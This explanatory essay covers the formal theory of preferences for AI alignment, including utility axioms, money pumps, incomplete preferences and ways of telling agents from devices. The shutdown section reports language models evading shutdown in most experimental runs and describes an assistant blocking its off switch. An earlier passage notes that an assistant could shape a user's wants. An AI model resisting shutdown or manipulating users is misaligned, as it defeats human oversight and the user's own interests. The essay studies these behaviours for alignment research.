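# Formal foundations of human preferences for AI value alignment

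## What a formal account of preference has to supply

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) summarises the common understanding of AI value alignment as the problem of building AI systems that act in accordance with people's preferences, values or intentions. Much of the technical work takes its idea of a preference from economics and decision theory, where a preference is a comparison in which an agent ranks one thing above another or ranks the two equally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this idea became fundamental to social science when Vilfredo Pareto and others gave up an older theory in which people pursue measurable quantities of pleasure. Pareto argued that nobody could measure these quantities accurately, so economists should use only the order in which people rank things. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in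 1944, then found ways to derive numerical values from such rankings.

Someone who builds an AI system to do what a person wants has to decide what "want" refers to, because the word covers several things that can differ. Suppose Ann says she wants fruit in the afternoons but buys cake most afternoons, and an AI assistant has to order her groceries for the coming week.

Real assistants face much the same task. The delivery company Instacart launched one, Clementine, to make it easier to decide what to buy (Moon, 2026, *Instacart now has its own AI assistant called Clementine*). Its competitor Gopuff has one that predicts the customer's next order (PYMNTS, 2026, *Gopuff Adds AI Shopping Assistant That Predicts Next Grocery Order*). An assistant that only predicted Ann's next order would put cake in her basket.

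### Rankings, numbers and policies

An *option* is one of the things Ann can choose between, and X is the set of all options. Logicians usually require the options to exclude one another, so "fruit" has to mean fruit and no cake. An *outcome* is what results from a choice. For example, if Ann chooses the option of ordering pears, the outcome may be that no pears arrive.

Ann's *preference relation* is her ranking of the options, pair by pair. The notation x ≼ y means that she finds y at least as good as x. If y ≼ x also holds, she is indifferent between them; if not, she strictly prefers y, written x ≺ y. A *utility function* U assigns a number to each option so that U(x) ≤ U(y) exactly when x ≼ y. So far the numbers represent only the order, so scoring cake 1 and fruit 2 describes the same preference as scoring cake 1 and fruit 900. Some rankings have no utility function. For one to exist,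 Ann must at least be able to compare any two options, and her comparisons must never run in a circle.

When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. *Expected utility* is the average of the utilities of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose fruit is worth 1 to Ann, cake 0.6 and an empty plate 0, and the shop runs out of fruit three days in ten and then sends nothing. Ordering fruit has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, which is higher than cake's 0.6, so the assistant should order fruit. If cake were worth 0.8, Ann would still rank the three in the same order, but the assistant should order cake.

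A week of groceries is a series of such choices, and each one alters the next, because Monday's apples are still in the bowl on Tuesday. Researchers usually model this as a *Markov decision process*. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, set out the ingredients. There are *states* (what is in the kitchen, what day it is) and *actions* (what to order), together with the probability of each starting state and of each next state given the current state and action. A *reward function* assigns a number to each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards the later they come. A *policy* π is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, such as "order fruit whenever the bowl is empty". Its value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards:

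J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

These values order policies, so a reward function also gives a ranking, but of policies instead of snacks. The assistant may also need a *world model*, which Gabriel (2020) describes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* as the part that lets an agent predict how its environment will respond. Without an accurate world model, an assistant that has Ann's rewards exactly right could still order from a shop that closed last month.

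### What Ann says, what she does, what she would want

None of this determines which ranking is Ann's. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) defines her *stated preferences* as the ones she reports and her *revealed preferences* as the ones that best explain her behaviour. Ann says she prefers fruit but buys cake. One tradition in economics relies on what people choose. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without any reference to mental states, though according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most economists did not go that far. Much AI training follows this tradition. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs, back to revealed preference theory.

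Gabriel discusses another candidate, *informed preferences*, meaning what Ann would want if she were rational and had the relevant facts. She might then prefer fruit, or she might still prefer cake if a daily slice does her no harm.

Ann's behaviour is common. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack to be delivered at a set time one week later, and 99 of them chose an apple or a banana over chocolate, crisps or nuts. When the experimenters brought the snacks, they let everybody choose again. Between 62 and 82 percent of those who had picked fruit now took something unhealthy, depending on how hungry the group was. At most 8 percent of any group switched from an unhealthy snack to fruit.

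A single set of tastes can produce this reversal. In an example from Read and van Leeuwen, the healthy item gives 25 units of satisfaction at once and 200 later, while the unhealthy one gives 100 at once and 100 later. Suppose Ann counts any satisfaction that isn't immediate at half its value. At the counter, fruit scores 25 + 100 = 125 and cake scores 100 + 50 = 150. When she orders a week ahead, all the satisfaction is in the future and counts half, so fruit scores 112.5 and cake scores 100. Someone who saw only her choice at the counter and someone who saw only her advance order would report opposite preferences, though both would have read her behavior correctly.

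Real grocery orders show a similar pattern. *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2010) examines more than a million orders from a North American online grocer. In general, the further ahead of delivery customers ordered, the larger the share of foods like vegetables and the smaller the share of foods like ice cream, though this did not hold between one day's notice and two. The paper also acknowledges that people may plan ahead when they would eat better anyway, so the delay itself may not be the cause. Still, the finding is a problem for Ann's assistant, because her answer may depend on when it asks.

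A formal account of preference has to specify which of a person's preferences count as the actual ones when they conflict. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), consider a guest who keeps eating from a bowl of chips and may be hoping that the host will take it away. They treat the preferences of the guest's long-run self as the actual ones. This is a sensible stipulation, but no amount of data about how much the guest eats would establish it.

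### Alignment as a formula

If we know which ranking is Ann's, it should be easy to define what it means for a machine to be aligned with her. In a 2018 sequence of posts called *Formal Alignment*, the researcher Gordon Worley tried to define alignment precisely enough for mathematicians to verify whether a proposed mechanism would achieve it.

Give the human H and the machine A utility functions U_H and U_A over the same options. To require U_A = U_H is to ask too much, since the machine will probably have preferences about matters, such as changes to its own workings, on which the human has none. To require U_A(x) ≥ U_H(x) for every x is to ask nothing intelligible, because the two scales share no unit: add 1,000 to all the machine's numbers and its ranking stays as it was. Worley therefore compares only the orders. By Statement 1, A is aligned with H over X if, for all x and y in X:

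U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y)

In Worley's gloss, the machine should share the human's preferences and never reverse their order, but may prefer either option where the human is indifferent. The formula does not match this gloss. If the machine is indifferent to everything, U_A is constant and U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) holds for every pair, so such a machine counts as aligned with Ann even though it ranks drain cleaner no lower than fruit or cake. And if Ann is indifferent between apples and pears, then U_H(apples) ≤ U_H(pears) and U_H(pears) ≤ U_H(apples) both hold. The same inequalities must then hold for U_A, so the machine must also be indifferent, although the gloss allows it to prefer either one.

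Strict inequalities avoid both results:

U_H(x) < U_H(y) implies U_A(x) < U_A(y)

Under the strict version, a machine with a constant U_A fails whenever Ann strictly prefers one option to another. If she is indifferent between apples and pears, neither U_H(apples) < U_H(pears) nor its reverse is true, so the machine may rank the two in any way. By contraposition, the strict version is equivalent to "U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y) implies U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y)", which is the converse of Statement 1. Skalse and colleagues define a condition similar to Worley's original. They call one reward function a *simplification* of another if it turns at least one strict preference between policies into a tie but never reverses a strict preference or breaks an existing tie. They noticed the same loophole, and call a simplification that ranks all policies equally "trivial".

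Worley dropped utility functions for different reasons. A utility function exists only for an orderly ranking, and people's rankings are often disorderly. Humanity has reached no consensus on its values, and a real machine, with limited computing power, can only approximate the ideal. Statement 2 therefore uses rankings without numbers: A is aligned with H over X if x ≼_H y implies x ≼_A y. Worley also lists antisymmetry among the requirements for a utility function, which looks like a slip, since antisymmetry would forbid Ann to be indifferent between two different fruits, and utility functions allow ties.

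Both faults remain after the change. Strict preferences fix them again but create another problem. Suppose Ann prefers cake to fruit, fruit to yoghurt, and yoghurt to cake. To be aligned in the strict sense, the assistant must have the same circular preferences, which is impossible for a machine with a utility function. Under Statement 2 as Worley wrote it, such a machine can comply, but only by being indifferent among all three.

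### The trouble with X

Both statements take the set of options X for granted, but specifying that set is the harder problem. X is a short list in a textbook problem, though in general it might contain beliefs, actions or outcomes. The assistant chooses among orders, which are actions, while Ann cares about her afternoons, which are outcomes. Even a list of goods is ambiguous. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or build a shelter.

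Whether an assistant is aligned can depend on which options X contains. Suppose Ann scores apples and pears 1 each and cake 0, while the assistant scores pears 2, apples 1 and cake 0. Over these three options the assistant is aligned in the strict sense, because it differs from Ann only in preferring pears to apples, and she is indifferent between them. Now add a fourth option, an order for pears that has a one in ten chance of bringing cake instead. Its expected utility is 0.9 for Ann, so she prefers the certain apples at 1. Its expected utility is 1.8 for the assistant, which therefore prefers the gamble. The assistant is no longer aligned, even though neither it nor Ann has changed how they score the original three options.

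Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when X contains every policy, including randomised ones, two reward functions can avoid all such reversals only if one of them is constant or both rank the policies identically. Over a finite set of policies, some other pairs of reward functions can avoid them too.

Worley's own solution was to make X a set of conscious thoughts, assuming that any genuine AI will be conscious and that all thoughts are ordered by preference. This assumption is contestable, and it makes the definition of alignment depend on a theory of machine consciousness.

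A simpler observation behind it does not depend on consciousness. Ann and the assistant each describe the options in their own terms, and each has only a model of the other. Worley's final statement therefore puts a condition on both parties. The machine's ranking must follow the ranking it attributes to the human, and the ranking the human attributes to the machine must agree with the human's own. The second condition is meant to let Ann tell whether the assistant is aligned. But neither condition requires the models to be accurate. If Ann prefers fruit to cake, the assistant could wrongly believe that she prefers cake and rank cake higher itself, while Ann wrongly believes that it ranks fruit higher. Both conditions would then hold, even though Ann would get cake every day instead of the fruit she prefers.

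A usable account must therefore answer three questions whose answers the formulas presuppose. The first is whether Ann ranks purchases, afternoons, or whole courses of life. The second is what makes a ranking hers if she has more than one. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each value, such as health or pleasure, its own ranking and combines these rankings, weighting each value by its importance to the person, so the question becomes what makes the weights hers. The third question is how her choices reveal the ranking when Sunday's order conflicts with Tuesday's purchase.

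A formal account also has to specify what a machine should do with the ranking. In December 2026 Instacart began testing advertisements inside Clementine, according to PYMNTS's *Instacart Tests Ads in AI Shopping Assistant Clementine* (2026), so an assistant may well serve interests other than the shopper's. *Constructive Alignment* points out that alignment that consists only in satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. For example, an assistant could satisfy every formula above by talking Ann into wanting cake and then delivering it.

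## From a ranking of options to a utility function

The assistant could weigh fruit against cake only because it had a number for the value of each. Ann never gave it these numbers, and she would struggle to come up with them. But von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if her ranking covers gambles over snacks as well as the snacks themselves, and obeys four axioms, the ranking alone determines the numbers, apart from a choice of scale.

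### Four axioms and a number for cake

Decision theorists call a gamble with known probabilities a *lottery*. The lottery pX + (1 − p)Y yields X with probability p and Y otherwise. A snack that is certain to arrive is also a lottery, with a probability of 1. As Thornley (2023) states the theorem in *There are no coherence theorems*, one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy these conditions.

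- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, Ann finds at least one of them at least as good as the other.
- *Transitivity*: if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she finds X at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if she strictly prefers X to Y, she also strictly prefers pX + (1 − p)Z to pY + (1 − p)Z, whatever Z is and for every p between 0 and 1.
- *Continuity*: if she strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

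Suppose Ann ranks fruit first, cake second and nothing last. The assistant may set u(fruit) = 1 and u(nothing) = 0, since two points on the scale are free. It then offers her a choice between cake for certain and a lottery that brings fruit with probability p and otherwise nothing. At p = 0.95 she takes the lottery, and at p = 0.4 she takes the cake. The axioms guarantee a single value in between at which she is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, then

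u(cake) = 0.7 × u(fruit) + 0.3 × u(nothing) = 0.7

Ann's answer that cake is as good as a 70 percent chance of fruit settles many other choices. Suppose a careless shop sends fruit five times in ten, cake four times and nothing once. Independence lets the assistant replace the cake in this lottery with a 70 percent chance of fruit. Ann's total chance of fruit becomes 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78, which is higher than 0.7, so she should prefer the careless shop to guaranteed cake. The proof of the theorem uses the same substitution to turn every lottery into some chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the lottery's expected utility.

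Any other utility function that represents Ann's ranking of lotteries has the form v = a·u + b, with a greater than zero. With a = 50 and b = 10, fruit scores 60, cake 45 and nothing 10, and the ranking stays the same. Fruit's score is a third higher than cake's on this scale but not on the original one, so the ratio between the two scores has no meaning. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. The step from cake to fruit is always three sevenths of the step from nothing to cake. The assistant also can't compare Ann's 0.7 with her neighbour's or with its own. The number isn't a measure of pleasure either, since it also reflects how willing Ann is to gamble.

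People who want absolute prohibitions reject continuity. For example, if Ann has a severe nut allergy, she may refuse to trade her cake for any lottery that includes a nut bar, even one that almost always gives her fruit. No finite utility for the nut bar can represent that refusal.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. Ann has no official figure for the chance that the shop runs out of pears on Tuesday. As Thornley notes, the theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage constructs the probabilities, too, from the agent's preferences. One can see how by offering Ann two vouchers for the same fruit, one valid if the pears run out and the other valid if a coin lands heads. If she picks the coin, she treats a shortage as less likely than one half. Replacing the coin with longer or shorter odds closes in on her probability. The method works only if the fruit is worth the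 same to her in either case. If a shortage of pears makes her crave fruit, she may pick the shortage voucher for that reason, and the assistant would mistake a taste for a belief. (A third theorem of this family, by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, lets preferences range over propositions.)

### What the theorem does not establish

A representation theorem describes agents who obey its axioms. It does not give anyone a reason to obey them, and it does not show that agents who do obey them compute utilities. Ann's choices could fit u(cake) = 0.7 perfectly even if she shops by habit, and a language model's answers could fit a utility function that the model never computes.

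For more than a decade, writers on AI safety drew a stronger conclusion from such theorems. They argued that any agent that does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose a *dominated strategy*, one that leaves it worse off in some respect it cares about and better off in none. They expected advanced machines to avoid such strategies and concluded that these machines would maximise expected utility. From this, many inferred that the machines would seek power and resist being switched off.

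Thornley checked the theorems that these writers cite and found that none supports the first step. Dominated strategies do not appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, or Bolker and Jeffrey. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem is about dominated strategies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. That leaves the *money pump*, a series of trades designed to take money from anyone who violates a given axiom. A money-pump argument needs assumptions about how an agent chooses when one trade follows another, so it is not a theorem about preferences alone.

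### Paying to go round in a circle

Suppose again that Ann prefers cake to fruit, fruit to yoghurt, and yoghurt to cake. She has a slice of cake. A trader offers her yoghurt for the cake and ten cents, and she accepts. The trader then offers fruit for the yoghurt and ten cents, and finally cake for the fruit and ten cents. Ann accepts both offers, so she has her cake back but has lost thirty cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which uses a stamp collector as its example, points out two assumptions. Ann must be able to combine snacks with money, and at each step she must still be willing to pay some sum for the swap, however much she has already paid.

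This version fails if Ann knows all three offers in advance, because she can reason backwards from the last. She would trade fruit for cake at the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with cake and less money. She prefers yoghurt to that, so she stops after the first trade and never pays for something she already had.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight leads Ann into the loss. She starts with the cake, and the trader announces the whole plan:

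1. Ann may pay ten cents to keep her cake and end the matter.
2. If she refuses, she may swap the cake for fruit.
3. If she refuses again, she may swap it for yoghurt.

She would take the yoghurt at the third offer because she prefers it to cake. So at the second offer she is choosing between fruit now and yoghurt later, and she would take the fruit. That makes the first offer a choice between cake minus ten cents and fruit. She pays if having cake rather than fruit is worth more than ten cents to her, even though she could have kept the cake for free by refusing all three offers.

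The argument assumes that Ann must choose at each point by looking only at what she can still get, a principle Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*. It also assumes that a set of preferences is irrational if it would lead to a loss in some possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson defends both assumptions and also offers money pumps for completeness and independence. His argument for continuity is only close to a money pump, because it doesn't show a certain loss. It shows that an agent who violates continuity might pay a cent to remove a 10 percent risk and still pay a cent to remove a one-in-a-million risk, which may look foolish.

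### Gaps in a ranking

Completeness can fail even though Ann always ends up choosing something. Thornley distinguishes two reasons she might have no strict preference, indifference and a *preferential gap*. If she is offered two pots with ten dollars in each, she is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot would make her prefer it. If she is offered a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, she may prefer neither, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. She then has a preferential gap. No utility function can describe it, because the egg and the album would need the same utility. The egg with a dollar would then have more utility than the album, even though she doesn't prefer it to the album.

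Philosophers disagree about how much such cases prove. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) identify when these cases reveal incompleteness, and conclude that they need not make rational choice impossible. On another reading, Ann's preference between egg and album is indeterminate rather than absent. Gustafsson argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that this difference is crucial to the money-pump argument for transitivity.

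The reason for the gap matters to someone building an assistant. The Stanford Encyclopedia distinguishes gaps that can be closed in exactly one way, for instance by giving the person more information, from gaps that can be closed in several ways and gaps that cannot be closed at all. Its example of the last kind is a person who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. Asking Ann a question may close a gap that comes from missing information, but an assistant that assigns a number where the gap is permanent attributes to her a preference she does not have.

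A trader might be able to exploit the gap. Suppose Ann has the egg, and the trader offers her the album for it, then offers the egg back for the album and a dollar. She has no preference against either trade, so she may accept both and end up with the egg and one dollar less, though her preferences don't force her to. Thornley suggests a rule that makes this loss impossible, under which an agent never chooses anything strictly worse than an option it has already turned down. Once Ann has given up the egg, the rule forbids her to take the egg minus a dollar, so she keeps the album.

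The rule also never makes her act against a strict preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers. To do so, it would have to make her reject an option X, because X is worse than something she refused earlier, and choose an option Y that is worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than what she refused. If she had foreseen that both later options were worse than the earlier one, she would have taken the earlier one instead of refusing it.

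Gustafsson rejects this way out. Once the egg has gone, he argues, it is a sunk cost, and Ann should compare only the album with the egg minus a dollar. Without the rule, he can construct a pump that works every time. Ann has the egg and knows that four offers may come, each made only if she refused the one before:

1. Keep the egg and pay one dollar.
2. Keep the egg and pay two dollars.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
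4. Swap the egg for the album and pay one dollar.

At the fourth offer, Ann might accept or refuse. She therefore takes the album at the third offer, because refusing could leave her with the album minus a dollar and could not get her anything she prefers to the album. At the second offer, she chooses between the egg minus two dollars and the album. This is another gap, so she might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore leave her with the egg minus two dollars, and could not get her anything she prefers to the egg minus one dollar. So she pays the dollar at the first offer, although she could have kept the egg for free by refusing all four offers.

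Thornley's rule blocks the pump. If Ann refuses the first offer, she will not accept the second, which is worse. If she refuses the album at the third, she will not buy it for a dollar at the fourth. She ends up with the egg or the album and pays nothing. The dispute is therefore about whether a refused option may influence a later choice. Gustafsson argues that rationality forbids this, but Thornley asks what advanced machines will do, and an engineer can build a machine that keeps a record of the options it refused.

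Others have reached similar results. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, argues that someone who cannot compare a diving holiday with a safari can still choose rationally over time. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that a related rule also protects agents with gaps in their preferences under uncertainty. The agent may pick any plan it now finds acceptable, unless it earlier preferred another plan that it also finds acceptable now.

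John Wentworth and David Lorell raise a different worry in *Why not subagents*, that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make commitments that complete those preferences. A machine that sticks to its past choices might, after enough of them, behave as though it had a full ranking. Petersen answers with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare hay with water. Once the mule walks towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally have set off towards the water. Petersen also proves that if an agent does not know which choices lie ahead and no new options turn up, every pair of options that the agent cannot compare stays that way. If new options do turn up, the number of options that the agent cannot compare permanently limits how far its preferences can fill in, so the gaps can last. But an observer who sees only the mule's walk would record a preference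 for hay.

### How people choose

People break the axioms even when no trader is trying to exploit them. The best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky tested a version of it in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 72 people to imagine choosing between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a lottery with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing, and 82 percent chose the certain sum. The same people also chose between a 33 percent chance of 2,500 and a 34 percent chance of 2,400, and 83 percent chose the chance at the larger prize.

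No utility function allows both majority choices. If u(0) = 0, the first choice implies that u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400), so 0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500). The second choice implies the reverse. The two problems differ only in a 66 percent chance of 2,400, which both options include in the first problem and neither includes in the second. Under independence, a part that both options share should not affect the choice. Sixty-one percent of the participants made both majority choices.

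Cycles are harder to count. In 1969 Tversky showed students gambles in which the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in small steps while the chance of winning rose from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24. Between neighbouring gambles, where the odds looked almost the same, several students favoured the bigger prize. Between the two extremes they favoured the better odds, which completes a circle. Tversky had picked these eight students out of eighteen because they leaned this way in a first session, so the experiment shows that such cycles occur but not how common they are in the population. (Groups can produce cycles by majority vote even when none of their members has one.)

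Small differences can also break transitivity without creating a cycle of strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between any two neighbouring cups, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

An assistant that fits one utility function to such choices will get some of them wrong. Its designer could treat the pattern in the Allais problem as an error and correct it, or could say that winning nothing feels worse after giving up a guaranteed 2,400, so that "nothing" is a different outcome in the two problems. The second description makes the choices consistent, but Gustafsson observes that if we may divide outcomes as finely as we like, the axioms no longer rule out any sequence of choices.

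### A machine with no preference about being switched off

Gaps in a ranking can be useful in a machine because complete preferences can lead it to resist shutdown. Suppose an assistant with complete preferences assigns 5 to running until Tuesday and 5 to running until Friday, so it is indifferent about which day Ann switches it off. If one extra apple raises the value of running until Friday to 5.1, the assistant prefers the longer run and has a reason to keep Ann away from the switch. Several theorems about resistance to shutdown generalise this problem, and all of them assume complete preferences.

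Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes dropping that assumption. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions that an agent goes through before shutdown. Thornley wants agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition abbreviated to POST. A million dollars would presumably close Ann's gap between egg and album, but no number of apples would make a POST agent prefer Friday to Tuesday.

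In the behavioural sense used here, an agent lacks a preference between two options if it sometimes picks one and sometimes the other. Lacking a preference between trajectory lengths need not make an assistant resist shutdown at random, because real actions only shift the probabilities of different lengths. Thornley proves that POST, together with some further conditions, implies that an agent never gives up anything it values to shift those probabilities.

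For example, suppose an assistant that leaves the switch alone has an even chance of a short run worth 4 or a long run worth 10, for an average of 7. Blocking the switch raises the chance of a long run to 90 percent, but the effort reduces the value of a short run to 3 and of a long run to 9. The average is then 8.4, so an assistant that maximised expected value would block the switch. A neutral assistant compares the two options separately for each run length, finds blocking worse in both cases, and leaves the switch alone.

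To train such agents, one gives them less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. An early trial by Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, used simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks on grids and to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

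−Σ Pr(L = l) log₂ Pr(L = l),

where L is the length of the trajectory. With two lengths available, this is 1 when the agent picks each half of the time and 0 when it always picks the same one. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length it has chosen.

The two types of network scored about 0.75 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness on grids they had not seen. They were 11 and 18 percent more useful, respectively, than networks with an ordinary reward, although those did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the random choices prevented overfitting. The probability that Qwen gave the longer option fell from 0.995 before training to 0.487 afterwards, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models still avoided the worse options of each length.

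A harder test used questions like the example above, where influencing the shutdown raises the expected score but lowers the score for each length. The models had trained only on choices between outcomes that were certain. According to *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Qwen's average probability of influencing the shutdown fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of questions on which influencing the shutdown was the most likely answer fell from 59 to about 1 percent for Qwen, and from 53 to 0 percent for Llama. On control questions, Qwen still chose to influence the shutdown when that improved the score for each length, as it should, but Llama had become reluctant even then. A probability of 0.30 is also far above zero, and choosing an option in a short written problem is much easier than managing a week of work on a computer.

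Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that usefulness, as Cullen and colleagues define it, ignores the coins an agent misses by stopping early. On one of Thorstad's grids, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more, which gives it time to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a neutral agent presses it half of the time and would do the same even if the longer run let it collect a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from everyday usefulness, and they leave a test of the latter to later work. They reply that rewarding total coins would teach agents to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove.

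Thorstad also doubts that designers need such a drastic remedy. A dog that wants to eat something foul may still drop it when its owner asks, and a machine might likewise want to carry on but stop when asked. He cites an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen language models that their next step would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models evaded it in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling the models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered Grok 4's rate to 2 percent. Those results support using clear instructions with models that mostly follow them. But Thornley and his co-authors intend POST as a failsafe for agents that have learned the wrong goals, and such agents may not follow instructions.

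## When a physical system counts as having preferences

Any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a stone on Ann's kitchen table maximises the function that assigns 1 to the history in which the stone lies exactly where it has lain and 0 to every other history. The same construction works for a thermostat, a falling leaf and Ann herself. It works even if her preferences among snacks are cyclic, because a utility function over histories can assign 1 to the history in which she makes exactly the trades she does.

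Such a function only restates the behaviour. It can't predict Ann's next purchase, because we can extend it to cover that purchase only after she has made it. Any measure of how far a system pursues goals must therefore exclude such functions, as MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*.

Language models have a triviality problem of their own. A model computes a score uᵢ for each token, or piece of text, that it might produce next. It then draws token i with probability

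exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where τ, the temperature, sets how random the draw is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this amounts to adding noise to every score and taking the highest total:

Uᵢ = uᵢ + τεᵢ

The εᵢ are independent draws from a standard Gumbel distribution. Economists call this a random utility model and use it to describe human choices. The result depends only on the rule for drawing tokens, so it holds both for a model that gives Ann sound advice and for one with scrambled weights that produces gibberish.

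### Patterns, causes and interpretations

In the simplest version of Samuelson's definition, Ann finds cake at least as good as fruit if she chooses cake from some set of options that also contains fruit. This definition is meaningful as long as the list of options is fixed in advance. The *weak axiom of revealed preference* requires that if she ever chooses cake when fruit is available, she never chooses fruit while rejecting cake when both are available.

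People violate the axiom, sometimes for good reasons. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite guest declines the last apple in the bowl but takes an apple when the bowl also holds an orange. One can keep the axiom by treating "the last apple" and "an apple" as different options, but as in the Allais problem, unlimited redescription would make any behaviour consistent with the axiom.

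Mentalists, such as the philosopher Daniel Hausman, hold that preferences are states of mind and choices are actions. They argue that choices often depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Ann might buy a cake because she wrongly believes it contains no sugar, and we could then infer little from her purchase about how she ranks sugary cake. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as which prize they win in a raffle.

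*Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives a recent account of this kind, drawing on evidence that minds contain simple representations of expected value that steer behaviour. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it has 600 calories. Mentalists typically deny that machines have preferences because they think machines have no states of mind, although a machine's behaviour may have the same structure as choice.

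According to Daniel Dennett, we can predict a system from its physical make-up, or we can take the *intentional stance* and treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The intentional stance is justified when it helps us predict the system. The philosopher Don Ross holds a related view, that preferences are real if they help explain and predict behaviour in ways that other descriptions don't. The utility function tailored to the stone fails this condition because it predicts nothing.

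These accounts would lead designers to build different assistants for Ann. A designer who follows Samuelson would record that she prefers fruit when ordering a week ahead and cake at the counter, and would have no further fact to look for. A designer who follows Hausman would treat her orders, purchases and answers as evidence about her state of mind, so the assistant would also have to find out what she believes about the cake. A designer who follows Dennett would look for the description that best predicts orders the assistant has not yet seen. That description might be a single set of tastes in which immediate satisfaction counts double.

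### Comparing agents with devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's comparison into a calculation. An observer sees a system's inputs x and outputs y. A *device* description maps inputs to outputs directly, for example "if the room is too cold, start heating". An *agent* description gives a goal, such as "keep the room close to the set temperature", and derives the outputs from it.

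The observer first computes the probability of the outputs under all device descriptions d, weighted by their prior probabilities w, and then does the same for all utility functions u:

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Here π_u is the policy of an agent that usually takes the best action for u but sometimes makes a mistake. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' theorem gives

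P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

A stone's fall is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a desire to reach the ground, because such a desire would not explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case because describing it as a device is about as simple as describing it as having a goal. Describing the Go program AlphaGo as a device would take a huge list of numerical weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. A prior that favours short descriptions also gives low probability to utility functions constructed to fit a particular behaviour, since they take about as much space to write down as the behaviour itself.

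Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent description treated the triangle as pursuing a balloon, and the device description treated it as reacting to its last move and whatever was in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles, the device description was much more likely. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was more than 900 times as likely. The agent description was also more likely when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the balloon was hard to reach.

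In one run the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allowed for changes of goal strongly favoured the agent description over the device description, but one who assumed a fixed goal would have favoured the device description. Ann similarly orders fruit on Sunday and takes cake on Tuesday, so whether she counts as an agent may depend on whether the observer's list includes agents who change their minds.

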